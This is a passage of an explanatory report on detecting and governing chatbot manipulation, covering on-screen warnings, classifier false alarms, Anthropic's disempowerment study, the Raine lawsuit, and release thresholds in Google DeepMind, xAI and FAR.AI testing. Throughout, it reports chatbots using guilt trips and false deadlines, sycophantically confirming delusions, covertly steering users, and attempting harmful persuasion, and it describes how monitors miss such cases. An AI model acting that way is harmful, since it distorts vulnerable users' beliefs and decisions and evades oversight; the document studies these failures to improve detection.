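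Cognitive forcing doesn't always work. Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds with 373 people who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies with the help of a biased AI system. None reduced the bias, and they were least useful for people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. The written response in AI Watchdog is weaker evidence against judging first, because participants wrote it after reading the manipulative reply.

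Having professionals make their own judgment before they see the AI's advice still seems worth trying where they have their own information. An investment adviser could write down which fund suits a client before opening the assistant's recommendation, and would then have to explain any change of mind. This takes time, which is a drawback if the firm bought the assistant to save time, but it also leaves a record of how often the adviser switches to the assistant's recommendation.

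The method fails if the manipulation has already reached the client. If the health chatbot has used guilt to talk the woman into counting calories, the dietitian will start from that wish when she makes her independent judgement, and may sincerely approve the plan. To catch the manipulation, the dietitian would have to ask why the woman wants to count calories, or read the conversation. A legal duty of human oversight can put a dietitian in the process without giving her the time or the transcript she needs to do this.

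### False alarms, fatigue and distrust

AI Watchdog's error rates would be much more troublesome outside the laboratory. In the group with the easily dismissed warning, the classifier caught about 87 per cent of the scripted manipulations but also flagged about 23 per cent of the other replies. If only 20 of every 1,000 replies from an ordinary chatbot were manipulative, the same rates would produce about 17 correct warnings and about 222 false ones, so more than nine in ten warnings would be false.

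Research on security warnings that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite found that people stop responding to repeated warnings, although varying the warnings' appearance slows the decline. Messages that interrupt a task are also easier to disregard than messages that arrive at a quieter moment. DISARM's designers interviewed 12 early users, who found a permanent panel of detected tactics overwhelming and hardly used it, so the final version interrupts users only once.

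Neither study can show how quickly people would tire of its warnings, because each lasted a single session. Designers could make a monitor warn less often by raising the threshold for an alarm, but it would then miss more manipulation. The right threshold depends on the context. A false alarm is easy to accept when someone asks whether to stop taking a medicine, but it would mostly be a nuisance when someone is choosing a novel.

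False alarms can also turn people against good advice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a 2026 study of wearable fact-checkers in which wrong alerts steered people away from accurate information. A health chatbot's true but frightening warning about a drug interaction could easily trigger a fear tag, which might lead the user to ignore the warning. The obvious way to find out how often this happens is to test an entirely honest chatbot, but neither the AI Watchdog nor the DISARM experiment included one.

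DISARM users showed some signs of wider distrust. Their agreement that AI assistants in general have their users' best interests at heart fell from 4.61 to 4.18 out of 7, while the group without DISARM barely changed. On three other questions about AI assistants, trust fell by similar amounts in both groups. The researchers asked these questions after telling everyone about the manipulation, so some of the loss of trust comes from learning about the manipulation, and some may be healthy. A meta-analysis of 33 experiments found that teaching people about manipulative tactics in advance improved their judgement without making them distrust everything, but that evidence comes mainly from static media such as news posts, not conversations.

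The opposite risk is that a warning system makes people feel too safe. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* calls this a "protective honeypot", in which exposing the manipulation implies that it is fine to keep talking. For someone in a crisis, or someone whose chatbot keeps returning to the same harmful suggestion, the best response may be to end the chat. The experiment required at least seven messages, so it couldn't measure how many people would have left after the first warning.

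## How problem conversations are found in live use

On-screen warnings can help the people who see them, but the developer can't tell from them which conversations are going wrong. The developer has to pick out the few that people should read, and it can miss a serious case at any stage of this selection.

### From traffic to a decision

A man might ask a general chatbot for help with a letter to his landlord and end up asking about his sleeping tablets. In a well-run system, an automated classifier gives his last few messages a high score for self-harm. A trained reviewer then reads the conversation and checks whether the score is right. If she can't tell how serious the danger is, she sends the conversation to a specialist such as a psychiatrist. Someone with authority then decides what to do, such as showing him a crisis line, limiting his account, or changing how the model answers everyone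 who asks about tablets.

A classifier mostly finds the problems its designers built it to detect. Reading a random sample of conversations can turn up other problems, but it easily misses rare ones.

Developers can also have software summarise conversations in bulk and show people only the patterns. This protects privacy and can reveal a problem that nobody thought to list. But the summaries leave out who the users are, so a developer might learn that thousands of people are asking about tablets without being able to help any of them. Protecting individuals also requires a classifier and a reviewer.

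### What people read, and what users agree to

Anthropic, which develops the Claude chatbots, published *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study based on summaries of conversations. The study used a tool called Clio, in which language models rate each conversation, describe what happened in it, group similar descriptions and summarize each group. The summaries contain illustrative phrases instead of exact quotations. Sharma and colleagues state that nobody viewed user data without permission.

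In a pilot for outside researchers, Anthropic also analysed about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations each for Stanford and Oxford, and about as many from its programming tool, Claude Code, for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the plans beforehand. The Claude Code conversations came from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. People who give this fairly general permission may not expect outside researchers to learn anything from their conversations, even in summary.

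The pilot excluded business customers and companies that build their own products on Claude, and Sharma and colleagues' study covered only consumer conversations. There are good reasons to keep clients' data confidential, but operators' hidden instructions are one of the main sources of manipulation, and neither project could have found manipulation in other companies' products built on the model.

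OpenAI's clinicians graded responses that the company had selected, not live traffic. Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* reports that in live use, OpenAI doesn't refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The company also acknowledged that its classifier sometimes underestimates how severe a conversation is. Without police referral, a self-harm flag can still lead to a crisis message, human review or a call to a family member, and the developer has to decide which.

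### What Anthropic found in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for "disempowerment", which they define as a person holding inaccurate beliefs, making value judgements that are not really their own, or acting in ways that don't fit their values. A transcript seldom shows what a person's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each kind of distortion.

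A small model first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe in each category. The rates in the table come from *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, an online summary of the study.

| Potential for | Moderate | Severe | Rate of severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
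| Reality distortion | The chatbot validates questionable beliefs | It confirms delusions or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user regularly asks it what is right or wrong | The user systematically hands over moral judgement | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user regularly delegates some significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions across their life | 1 in 6,000 |

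The model also rated four conditions that might make distortion more likely: vulnerability, emotional attachment, dependence on the chatbot, and treating it as an authority. About 1 conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. Distortion was generally more common where these conditions were more severe, so they are useful for choosing which conversations to review.

To validate the ratings, the researchers compared them with human ones, and more than 95 per cent fell within one level of the human rating. This is a loose test on a four-level scale, because a program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on everything except the severe cases, which matter most. The screening model also kept only about 90 per cent of the conversations that had a moderate or severe rating on any measure, so the true rates may be somewhat higher. Sharma and colleagues caution against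 reading their figures as precise.

Even low rates can affect many people. The researchers estimate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for reality distortion.

Some transcripts showed that the distortion had actually happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In another 0.018 per cent, users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message the chatbot had written and then regretting it, often saying "It wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because people who regret a message may never tell the chatbot.

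The problems were most common in conversations about personal subjects. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with about 5 per cent on health and less than 1 per cent on software development, which made up about 40 per cent of the traffic. A later Anthropic study, which Willison (2026) quotes, found a similar pattern in conversations in which people sought personal guidance. Sycophancy appeared in 9 per cent of those conversations overall, but in 25 per cent of the ones about relationships and 38 per cent of the ones about spirituality.

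None of these figures measures how often chatbots manipulate users. A user who asks for the exact words of a break-up message and sends them has handed over a decision, but the chatbot may not have bypassed her judgement. The overlap with manipulation is greatest in reality distortion, where the most common mechanism was sycophantic agreement and outright invention was rare. Typically the user asked for confirmation, the chatbot gave it, and the user built on it. A classifier based on Google DeepMind's eight cues, which leave out flattery, could miss many of these conversations.

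### Whether the problem is growing

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent.

The increase began around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually for months, so the new models don't fully explain it. A shift towards personal subjects doesn't fully explain it either, because the rates also rose within the riskiest subjects. Perhaps the people leaving ratings changed. As models make fewer ordinary mistakes, fewer users complain about broken code, and troubling conversations become a larger share of those that users rate. The study can't distinguish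 this from a real deterioration.

### Why good ratings can hide the problem

Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion a thumbs-up more often than average, in all three categories. They also did so when they had actually adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only when a transcript showed distorted actions or value judgements, and users in those conversations often expressed regret.

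This makes sense because people rate a conversation by how it seems to them at the time. The man with the café would probably have given his chatbot a thumbs-up the night before he signed the lease. A person whose chatbot has just agreed that his colleagues are spying on him may be grateful to be believed. If a developer sends its reviewers only the thumbs-down conversations, they will see the regretted messages but miss most of the delusions.

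The ratings don't prove that people prefer to have their judgement distorted. Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more honest reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts which responses people will approve of and is used to train chatbots. On 360 invented prompts, selecting the responses it scored highest didn't change the rate of disempowering responses much. That is less worrying than the raw ratings, but it means ordinary training may do little to correct the problem.

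### Why most flags are false

Even a classifier much more accurate than AI Watchdog's would raise mostly false alarms in live traffic. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 has a serious problem. A classifier catches 90 per cent of these (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others (its false-positive rate). In one million conversations, the result would be:

| | Affected | Not affected | Total |
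|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags, or about one in twelve, are correct, because unaffected conversations outnumber affected ones 999 to 1.

Reviewers would need about 908 hours to read every flagged conversation at five minutes each. If a million conversations arrive every day, that would take about 113 people working eight-hour days. For 100 million conversations a day, it would take more than 11,000 people. Five minutes is also too short to review a conversation with hundreds of messages.

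The reviewers will make mistakes too. If they recognise 80 per cent of the real cases they see and wrongly pass on 5 per cent of the false alarms, the specialist receives 720 real cases and about 500 false alarms. By then the process has missed 280 of the original 1,000 real cases, including the 100 that the classifier never flagged.

Taking drastic action automatically after a single flag would therefore be a mistake. A developer that suspended accounts or called parents on that basis would be wrong eleven times out of twelve. Automatically showing a crisis line is easier to justify, because an unnecessary one takes only a few seconds of the user's time.

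Repeated flags are much better evidence than a single flag. Someone who has 100 harmless conversations has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false flag, but only about a 0.3 per cent chance of five or more if the errors are independent. The errors often aren't independent. For example, a crime novelist may set off the same classifier every day, though a reviewer can usually recognise the novelist quickly, especially if she looks at the whole account.

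Concentrating on risky subjects also helps. If one in 20 of those conversations is manipulative, about 83 per cent of the same classifier's flags would be correct. In practice it might do worse, because an honest conversation about a failing marriage looks more like a manipulative one than a conversation about code does.

### Graded scores and missed cases

The cut-off for flagging a conversation matters as much as the classifier. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) had AI assistants advise simulated users on eight kinds of decision, from what to eat for lunch to whether to report wrongdoing at work. A fifth of the assistants had instructions to steer the user towards a decision that contradicted the user's goals.

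To find malicious assistants, a language model first summarised what each speaker seemed to intend, then used those summaries to judge the conversation. When it had to answer yes or no, it missed 73 per cent of the malicious assistants. When it gave a manipulation score from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted anything above a low threshold as malicious, it missed 20 per cent.

The improvement came with false positives. The paper's abstract reports none, but its detailed results show 15 among 6,520 harmless conversations with yes-or-no answers, and 129 with scores. Nearly half of the 129 involved ethical dilemmas, perhaps because an honest warning that a whistleblower may lose her job resembles an attempt to frighten her.

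In the study, where a fifth of the assistants were malicious, 129 false alarms were easy to tolerate. In live traffic, perhaps one conversation in 1,000 is affected. At the same error rates, the yes-or-no version would find about 270 of the 1,000 real cases per million conversations and raise 2,300 false alarms. The scored version would find about 800 and raise nearly 20,000 false alarms, or roughly 33 extra false alarms for each extra case found. Whether the extra cases justify the extra false alarms depends on the context, as with on-screen warnings. Scores also let reviewers start with the highest-scoring conversations.

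Both the users and the manipulators were simulated, and the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are now old. Conversations had at most two rounds of advice. The researchers chose the threshold because it performed best, so it might do worse on new conversations.

Assistants that planned their approach got lower manipulation scores but were more successful. With planning, simulated users accepted the bad advice in 15 per cent of cases after one recommendation and 36 per cent after a second, compared with 2 and 6 per cent without planning. If real manipulation works the same way, the cases a classifier finds most easily may matter least.

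### Signals from outside

Users, clinicians, journalists and courts can report what a classifier has missed. Users' complaints work best when the harm is obvious to them, as when they regret sending a message. Clinicians can recognise harm that their patients don't. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 article by Østergaard and colleagues, in a mental health journal, on delusions that emerged from conversations with chatbots. But psychiatrists see only the people who reach their clinics, and they may not have the transcripts.

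Lawsuits sometimes reveal transcripts. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes two plaintiffs who allege that months of psychological manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis. A third suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his parents allege that 23 days before he died, he asked ChatGPT about ending his life, and that OpenAI could flag dangerous conversations but alerted nobody.

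By December 2026, the Habib case was one of 33 coordinated lawsuits against the company, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026). The number of suits is a poor guide to how common the harm is, because families sue when the harm is severe, they still have the messages and they can find a lawyer. Suits can also share a source. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that eight US state attorneys general announced suits on 14 October 2026 that used the same counsel and contained large identical passages. The overlap gives the suits more political weight, but it also means that the eight states did not each discover the problem independently.

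Journalists make cases known to people who don't read court filings. Matthew and Maria Raine brought the best-known case in August 2025, after the death of their son Adam. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Encouraged Suicidal Teen Not To Seek Help, Lawsuit Claims* credits Kashmir Hill of the *New York Times* with first reporting it. Signals from outside a company tend to arrive late, and in the Raine case OpenAI allegedly had many internal signals.

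### The Raine case: flags without a trigger

Adam Raine's parents found his conversations with ChatGPT only when they searched his devices after his death. Adam, who was 16, died by suicide in California on 11 April 2025. He had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous September. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, which the law firm prepared for his parents' lawsuit in October 2025, alleges that the chatbot became his closest confidant, drew him away from his family and gave him information about suicide methods.

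The complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50 per cent confidence and 23 above 90 per cent. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The lawyers also allege that ChatGPT's memory recorded his age, and that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations or sent them to a human reviewer but never stopped one.

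A count of flags can mislead when a user writes a lot. According to the complaint, Adam was having more than 300 chats a day by April. If each chat were a single message, a classifier with a 1 per cent false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 20 of his messages a week. But he also allegedly mentioned suicide 213 times, and the 23 flags above 90 per cent confidence would be hard to dismiss as false positives. If the allegations are accurate, a trained reviewer would have recognised the emergency within a few minutes.

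The classifier allegedly also failed on Adam's last photograph, which showed preparations for his suicide but scored 0 per cent for self-harm risk. A system that judged each item separately would have found nothing wrong with it, but one that considered the whole account would have had months of warnings. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims up to 99.8 per cent accuracy in detecting self-harm, but accuracy means little for rare events. If one message in 1,000 concerned self-harm, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.9 per cent accurate.

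If the complaint is accurate, OpenAI's systems flagged self-harm, but the company had no rule requiring a named person to act when the flags reached a certain number or confidence. The lawyers contrast this with copyright, where ChatGPT automatically refuses to reproduce a protected book, although that is much easier than deciding how to respond to a suicidal teenager.

OpenAI called the death a tragedy but argued that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said in its filing that the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. The company also attributed the harm to his "misuse" of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

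The hundred or so referrals support OpenAI's case that ChatGPT didn't encourage the boy, though the complaint quotes other messages in which it allegedly did. They don't help the company much on whether the conversations should have been escalated. If ChatGPT directed him to seek help 100 times, it had detected the danger each time, and repeating the advice was evidently not enough.

OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. The Raines' complaint quotes a company post from the day they sued, which gives the example of a chatbot that first directs a user to a suicide hotline but, after many messages, gives an answer that violates the safeguards. Checking only the model's first response would miss this failure, so it is one of the best reasons to monitor accounts over time.

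These claims remain allegations. The Hindustan Times account of the case, from November 2026, mentions no court verdict on them. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported on 1 December that families in the wider litigation were still finding out whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

The legal duty to act on a flag is also in dispute. According to *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026), OpenAI argued in November 2026, in separate suits over a mass shooting in Canada, that it has no psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about credible threats. The argument has some merit, since a therapist knows her patients and a classifier is usually wrong about a single message. But a company can set a threshold for acting on flags without committing to call the police. It could require a trained reviewer to read, within hours, any account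 with several high-confidence flags, and give a named clinician the authority to decide what happens next.

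## Which test results hold back a release

A developer can decide which test results would stop a release before a model has any users. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out a procedure for this, covering manipulation as well as dangers such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Google DeepMind (2025) added manipulation in the framework's third version, published in September 2025.

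### How Google DeepMind decides

The framework centres on Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), levels of ability at which a model could pose a severe risk without mitigations. A model reaches the manipulation CCL if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind calls this CCL exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

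Someone has to judge how the small effects found in a study would translate into severe damage across millions of users, as with significant harm in Article 5.

Before first releasing a new frontier model outside the company, staff run "early warning evaluations" and compare the results with an alert threshold, which they set somewhat below the CCL as a safety buffer. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) explains that, because of this buffer, if a model stays below the alert threshold, the company can assume that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the CCL.

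If a new model crosses the alert threshold for manipulation, staff first assess how close it is to the CCL and how much risk it poses, consulting outside experts "as needed". They then write a response plan. Most plans would consist mainly of mitigations, such as further safety training, monitoring, identity checks and action against accounts that misuse the model. But a plan may also change the alert threshold itself, if staff conclude that the risk is still acceptable and that the model's capabilities "remain distant from a CCL".

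It makes sense to allow this because nobody yet knows how large an effect in a study indicates danger, so the first threshold may well be too low. However, the people who decide that it was too low work for the company that wants to release the model, and they decide after seeing the result.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a similar change for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the alert threshold for these weapons. Google DeepMind then revised its framework, which it considers better calibrated to real-world harm as a result. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the new threshold, even though it did better on one set of biology questions. The company kept its mitigations in place, so the revision may have made little practical difference, but outsiders can't tell how much of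 the result came from the model and how much from the new threshold.

If a model reaches the CCL itself, staff assess the risk that remains after mitigations. They must also write a safety case, an argument that the severe risks are acceptably low. The model can go to the public only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. Reviewers may consider how many people will have access, how often people have attempted this kind of misuse, and whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

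That last consideration is reasonable for a single release, since a fraudster whom Gemini refuses to help could use the rival instead. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful company sets the standard for the others.

A model can cross an alert threshold and still be released. Gemini 3 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks when it solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges. But on a more realistic set of 13 challenges, it solved none from start to finish, so Google DeepMind concluded that it was still below the critical capability level (CCL) and released it with mitigations.

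Later versions of a model need a new assessment only if they have gained meaningful capabilities and staff believe the gain could undermine the case for release. An update that mainly makes a chatbot more flattering, as a 2025 update to GPT-4o did, could therefore be released under these rules without a new manipulation test.

### What the Gemini tests found

For the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind tested 610 people in Britain with the same basic method as in its nine experiments. It assigned 421 of them to talk to a model that was told to persuade them and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use, while the other 189 read cards.

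On most measures, both Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro influenced people more than the cards did. The difference between the two models was not statistically significant, and Google DeepMind reports that the results did not come near the alert threshold.

Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, both when instructed to manipulate and when its only task was to help the user reach a decision. The increase did not count against release because the CCL concerns what a model can do when someone misuses it. Google DeepMind therefore relied mainly on efficacy, and promised to keep monitoring the cues and explore further mitigations. For ordinary users, the increase without manipulative instructions is arguably the more worrying result, but the framework sets no threshold for it.

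Gemini 3.1 Pro followed in February 2026. Its highest odds ratio compared with the baseline was 3.6, the same as Gemini 3 Pro's, and Google DeepMind again placed the model below the alert threshold without giving the threshold's value. Akbulut and colleagues later reported an odds ratio of 4.76 for Gemini 3 Pro in finance. Outsiders cannot tell whether that figure would have crossed the threshold in the release test.

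Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has about 15 pages on manipulation, including a section on independent testing. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes the report's summary, in which Google DeepMind writes that it cannot rule out that the model, without mitigations, is approaching several thresholds concerning cyberattacks, biological weapons, and the ability to evade human oversight. Manipulation is not on the list, which suggests that the results there were less alarming, although the omission does not show that the model passed. The report's chapter on safeguards against misuse also has sections on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological harm, but none on manipulation.

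Without a fixed standard, a developer can also choose whichever comparison favors its model. In the Argon report, according to thezvi, Google DeepMind compares Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always comes out ahead. Sycophancy is the clearest example. Requiring developers to name the comparison model before testing would prevent this kind of selection.

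### xAI's codeword game

xAI tests manipulation much more simply. Its card for Grok 4.20 reports results from MakeMeSay, a game that OpenAI devised for two models. One model tries to get the other to say a codeword without using the word itself. It loses if the other model guesses the codeword or hasn't said it after 15 turns. If the word were "umbrella", for example, the first model might start a conversation about the weather in London.

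Grok 4.20 won 8 per cent of its games against a non-reasoning version of Grok 3 Mini, an older and smaller model. Grok 4 had won 13 per cent. xAI concludes that because Grok 4.20 does badly at such a simple game, it poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion.

This doesn't necessarily follow, because a model probably doesn't have to be good at the game to manipulate people. The health chatbot used a guilt trip and a false deadline, neither of which would help much in getting another model to say "umbrella". An investment assistant that steers a pensioner towards a bad fund can name the fund, whereas a model playing the game has to avoid saying the word itself. The newer model also did worse than its predecessor, which is a little odd. The game may measure a narrow skill, or the difference may be luck, since xAI doesn't state how many games the models played.

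The card contains other tests that are closer to what users would experience. The figures in the table are for the single-agent version of Grok 4.20.

| What the test counts | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Wins in the codeword game | 13% | 8% |
| Answers that change after the user suggests a wrong one | 7% | 4% |
| Answers that differ substantially with the user's stated belief | 36% | 35% |
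| Cases in which the model validates a user's delusions | 4% | 2% |
| Cooperation with misuse when standing instructions encourage it | 16% | 32% |

xAI gives no pass mark for any of these. The two middle rows on changed answers both measure sycophancy, but one gives Grok 4.20 a rate of 4 per cent and the other 35 per cent. A promise to keep sycophancy below 10 per cent would mean nothing unless it specified the test.

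The figure in the last row doubled between the two models. xAI describes this as a side effect of better instruction-following, and believes that, with safeguards, the model poses no significantly greater risk than earlier generations. The test covers misuse in general, but the result matters here because an operator's hidden instructions are one of the main sources of manipulation. If xAI had published a limit beforehand, readers could check whether 32 per cent was within it.

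### An outside check for regressions

Outsiders can repeat some tests whenever a company releases a new model. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, did this with its Attempt-to-Persuade Eval, which measures how often a model tries to persuade a user when instructed to. The topics range from whether cake is better than pie to recruitment for terrorism. In the first round, in August 2025, many models that would have refused to help with a crime readily tried to persuade someone else to commit one. Even the most cautious model attempted persuasion in about a quarter of the clearly harmful cases.

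In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in February with newer models. On the clearly harmful topics, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion less than 10 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro did so about 90 per cent of the time, up from 35 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These figures show that a company can lose a safety improvement from one release to the next, though all of these models now have successors that the figures don't cover. The rates for Gemini Pro models rose and fell over the preceding year with no overall trend, including between versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A framework that requires retesting only after a gain in capability could easily miss such changes.

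Google DeepMind had found Gemini 3 Pro to be below its alert threshold three months earlier. The two results are compatible because Google DeepMind measured how much the model influenced people, while FAR.AI tested whether it would try to. FAR.AI's result is harder to reconcile with the outside testing in Google DeepMind's report. Those testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and their classifier found few overtly harmful responses.

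The instructions given to the model are probably the explanation. Kowal and colleagues ordered the model to persuade the user and told it to try as if its life depended on it. When they removed that line and another that described the exchange as research, Gemini 3 Pro still attempted persuasion on 75 per cent of the harmful topics. The outside testers may not have given it such orders. A company that tests only ordinary requests would not learn what the model does for a malicious operator.

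The amount of reasoning made a larger difference than the wording. Gemini 3 Pro attempted harmful persuasion about 90 per cent of the time on its low reasoning setting and about 25 per cent on its high one. If the pass mark had been 50 per cent, Google could have passed or failed the same model by choosing the setting. A trigger should therefore specify the setting, or use the worst result from any setting customers can choose. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind concentrated on Deep Think, a mode for harder reasoning. This makes sense for testing what a model can do, but it could underestimate how often the model attempts harmful persuasion in ordinary use.

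FAR.AI's test counts attempts, so it doesn't measure whether anyone would be convinced. A model could also refuse every extreme request and still use flattery to get someone to sign a lease they can't afford. But the test is well suited to catching regressions because it is public and can stay the same from one version to the next. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored near zero on the harmful topics at every reasoning setting, which suggests that developers can fix the problem.

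### Why a trigger needs a sample size

Kowal and colleagues dispute Google DeepMind's reading of its own efficacy results. They note that the average odds of belief change roughly doubled between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, but that the study was too small to show whether the increase was real. Their objection is fair, but they also call greater persuasiveness the most likely explanation, which seems too confident when some error bars spanned almost the entire chart.

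Suppose each model in such a study talked to 421 people and swayed about half of them. By a rough calculation, the study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between the models only if the difference was about 10 percentage points or more. It would usually miss the difference between an old model that swayed 50 per cent of people and a new one that swayed 55 per cent.

Counting cues is much cheaper than recruiting people, but the same problem arises. Suppose a developer promises to hold back any version that uses manipulative cues significantly more often than the last one. The old version uses them in 2 per cent of replies and the new version in 3 per cent. To see whether chance could explain the rise, the developer divides it by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary from one sample to another:

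z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(2p(1 − p) / n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, p is their average, and n is the number of replies from each version. Researchers usually call a result significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because chance alone would produce a value that extreme only 5 per cent of the time.

The same two rates, 2% and 3%, can lead to different decisions depending on the number of replies tested. With 1,000 replies from each version, the counts are 20 and 30, and z = 0.01 / 0.0070 = 1.4, so the developer can release the model. With 5,000 replies from each, the counts are 100 and 150, and z = 0.01 / 0.0031 = 3.2, so the developer must hold it back.

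If the true rate had risen from 2 to 3 per cent, the smaller test would detect the increase about 30 per cent of the time, and the larger one nearly 90 per cent of the time.

Even 5,000 replies may not be enough if they come from too few conversations. A chatbot that has guilt-tripped a user once is probably more likely to do it again in the same conversation, so the developer learns less from ten replies in one conversation than from ten replies in different ones. If the 5,000 replies came from 500 conversations of ten replies each, with a correlation of 0.2 between replies in the same conversation, they would provide only as much information as about 1,800 independent replies. The z value would fall from 3.2 to 1.9, just short of significance.

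Testing many cues separately makes false alarms more likely. If a developer tests Google DeepMind's eight cues one by one and none has really changed, there is still about a one in three chance that at least one will show a significant difference by luck, assuming the cues vary independently. The developer should decide in advance whether a single cue can hold back a release or whether only the overall rate counts.

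A rule that requires a significant increase before holding back a release also rewards developers for running small tests, since a small test rarely finds one. A better rule would make the developer show that any increase is small. Suppose the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase has to be below one percentage point. If both versions use cues in exactly 2 per cent of replies, a test with 1,000 replies from each puts the upper end at about 1.2 points, so the developer has to collect more data. With 5,000 independent replies from each, the upper end is 0.55 points and the model passes.

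### Fixed thresholds and private judgement

A company that keeps its threshold private and decides for itself whether a model has crossed it will struggle to convince anyone that the threshold matters. The frontierrisk post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, written by someone at the AI governance research institute GovAI, makes a related criticism. The post describes the April update as an improvement but finds the framework's account of governance thin. Google DeepMind doesn't say who can block a release, what happens when internal teams disagree, when outside experts would take part, or what information they would receive. A trigger has to oblige a named party to act, and outsiders can't tell who "the appropriate governance function" is.

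Google DeepMind argues that the science of risk assessment is still developing, so its assessments will often be partly subjective. In the finance experiments, for example, a fixed limit of 4 on the odds ratio would have counted the weakness of the cards against the model. Someone has to check how the test worked before interpreting the number.

But this is an argument for being able to change a threshold, which Google DeepMind could do in public. It could publish a provisional figure with a date, then record each change and the reason for it. Keeping the figure secret wouldn't stop the developer from training its models to pass, because the developer already knows it.

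thezvi has a similar worry about the industry's growing reliance on holistic assessments, in which a company runs many tests and then decides how things look overall. The approach can work in a company with a strong safety culture, he argues, but it fails completely if the people in charge only want to appear safe. He considers the major laboratories' decisions reasonable so far, which is a point in favour of flexibility. He also complains that none of them will commit to anything, and it is hard to see how good decisions in the past would bind a company that is losing to a competitor.

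The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, limits this freedom somewhat. It requires signatories to assess four risks, one of which is harmful manipulation. METR (2025) published a framework, written as a developer's commitments, that uses the same four categories: manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The framework also includes a method for determining when a risk becomes unacceptable. A company that signs the code can't ignore manipulation, but it sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it still has a good deal of control over how much manipulation is too much.

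Both the code and Google DeepMind's framework focus on large-scale harm. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe. It set one for weapons and one for a model's ability to evade oversight, but none for manipulation. A chatbot that made a few thousand lonely people dependent on it would probably not reach the manipulation CCL, though it might badly harm many of them.

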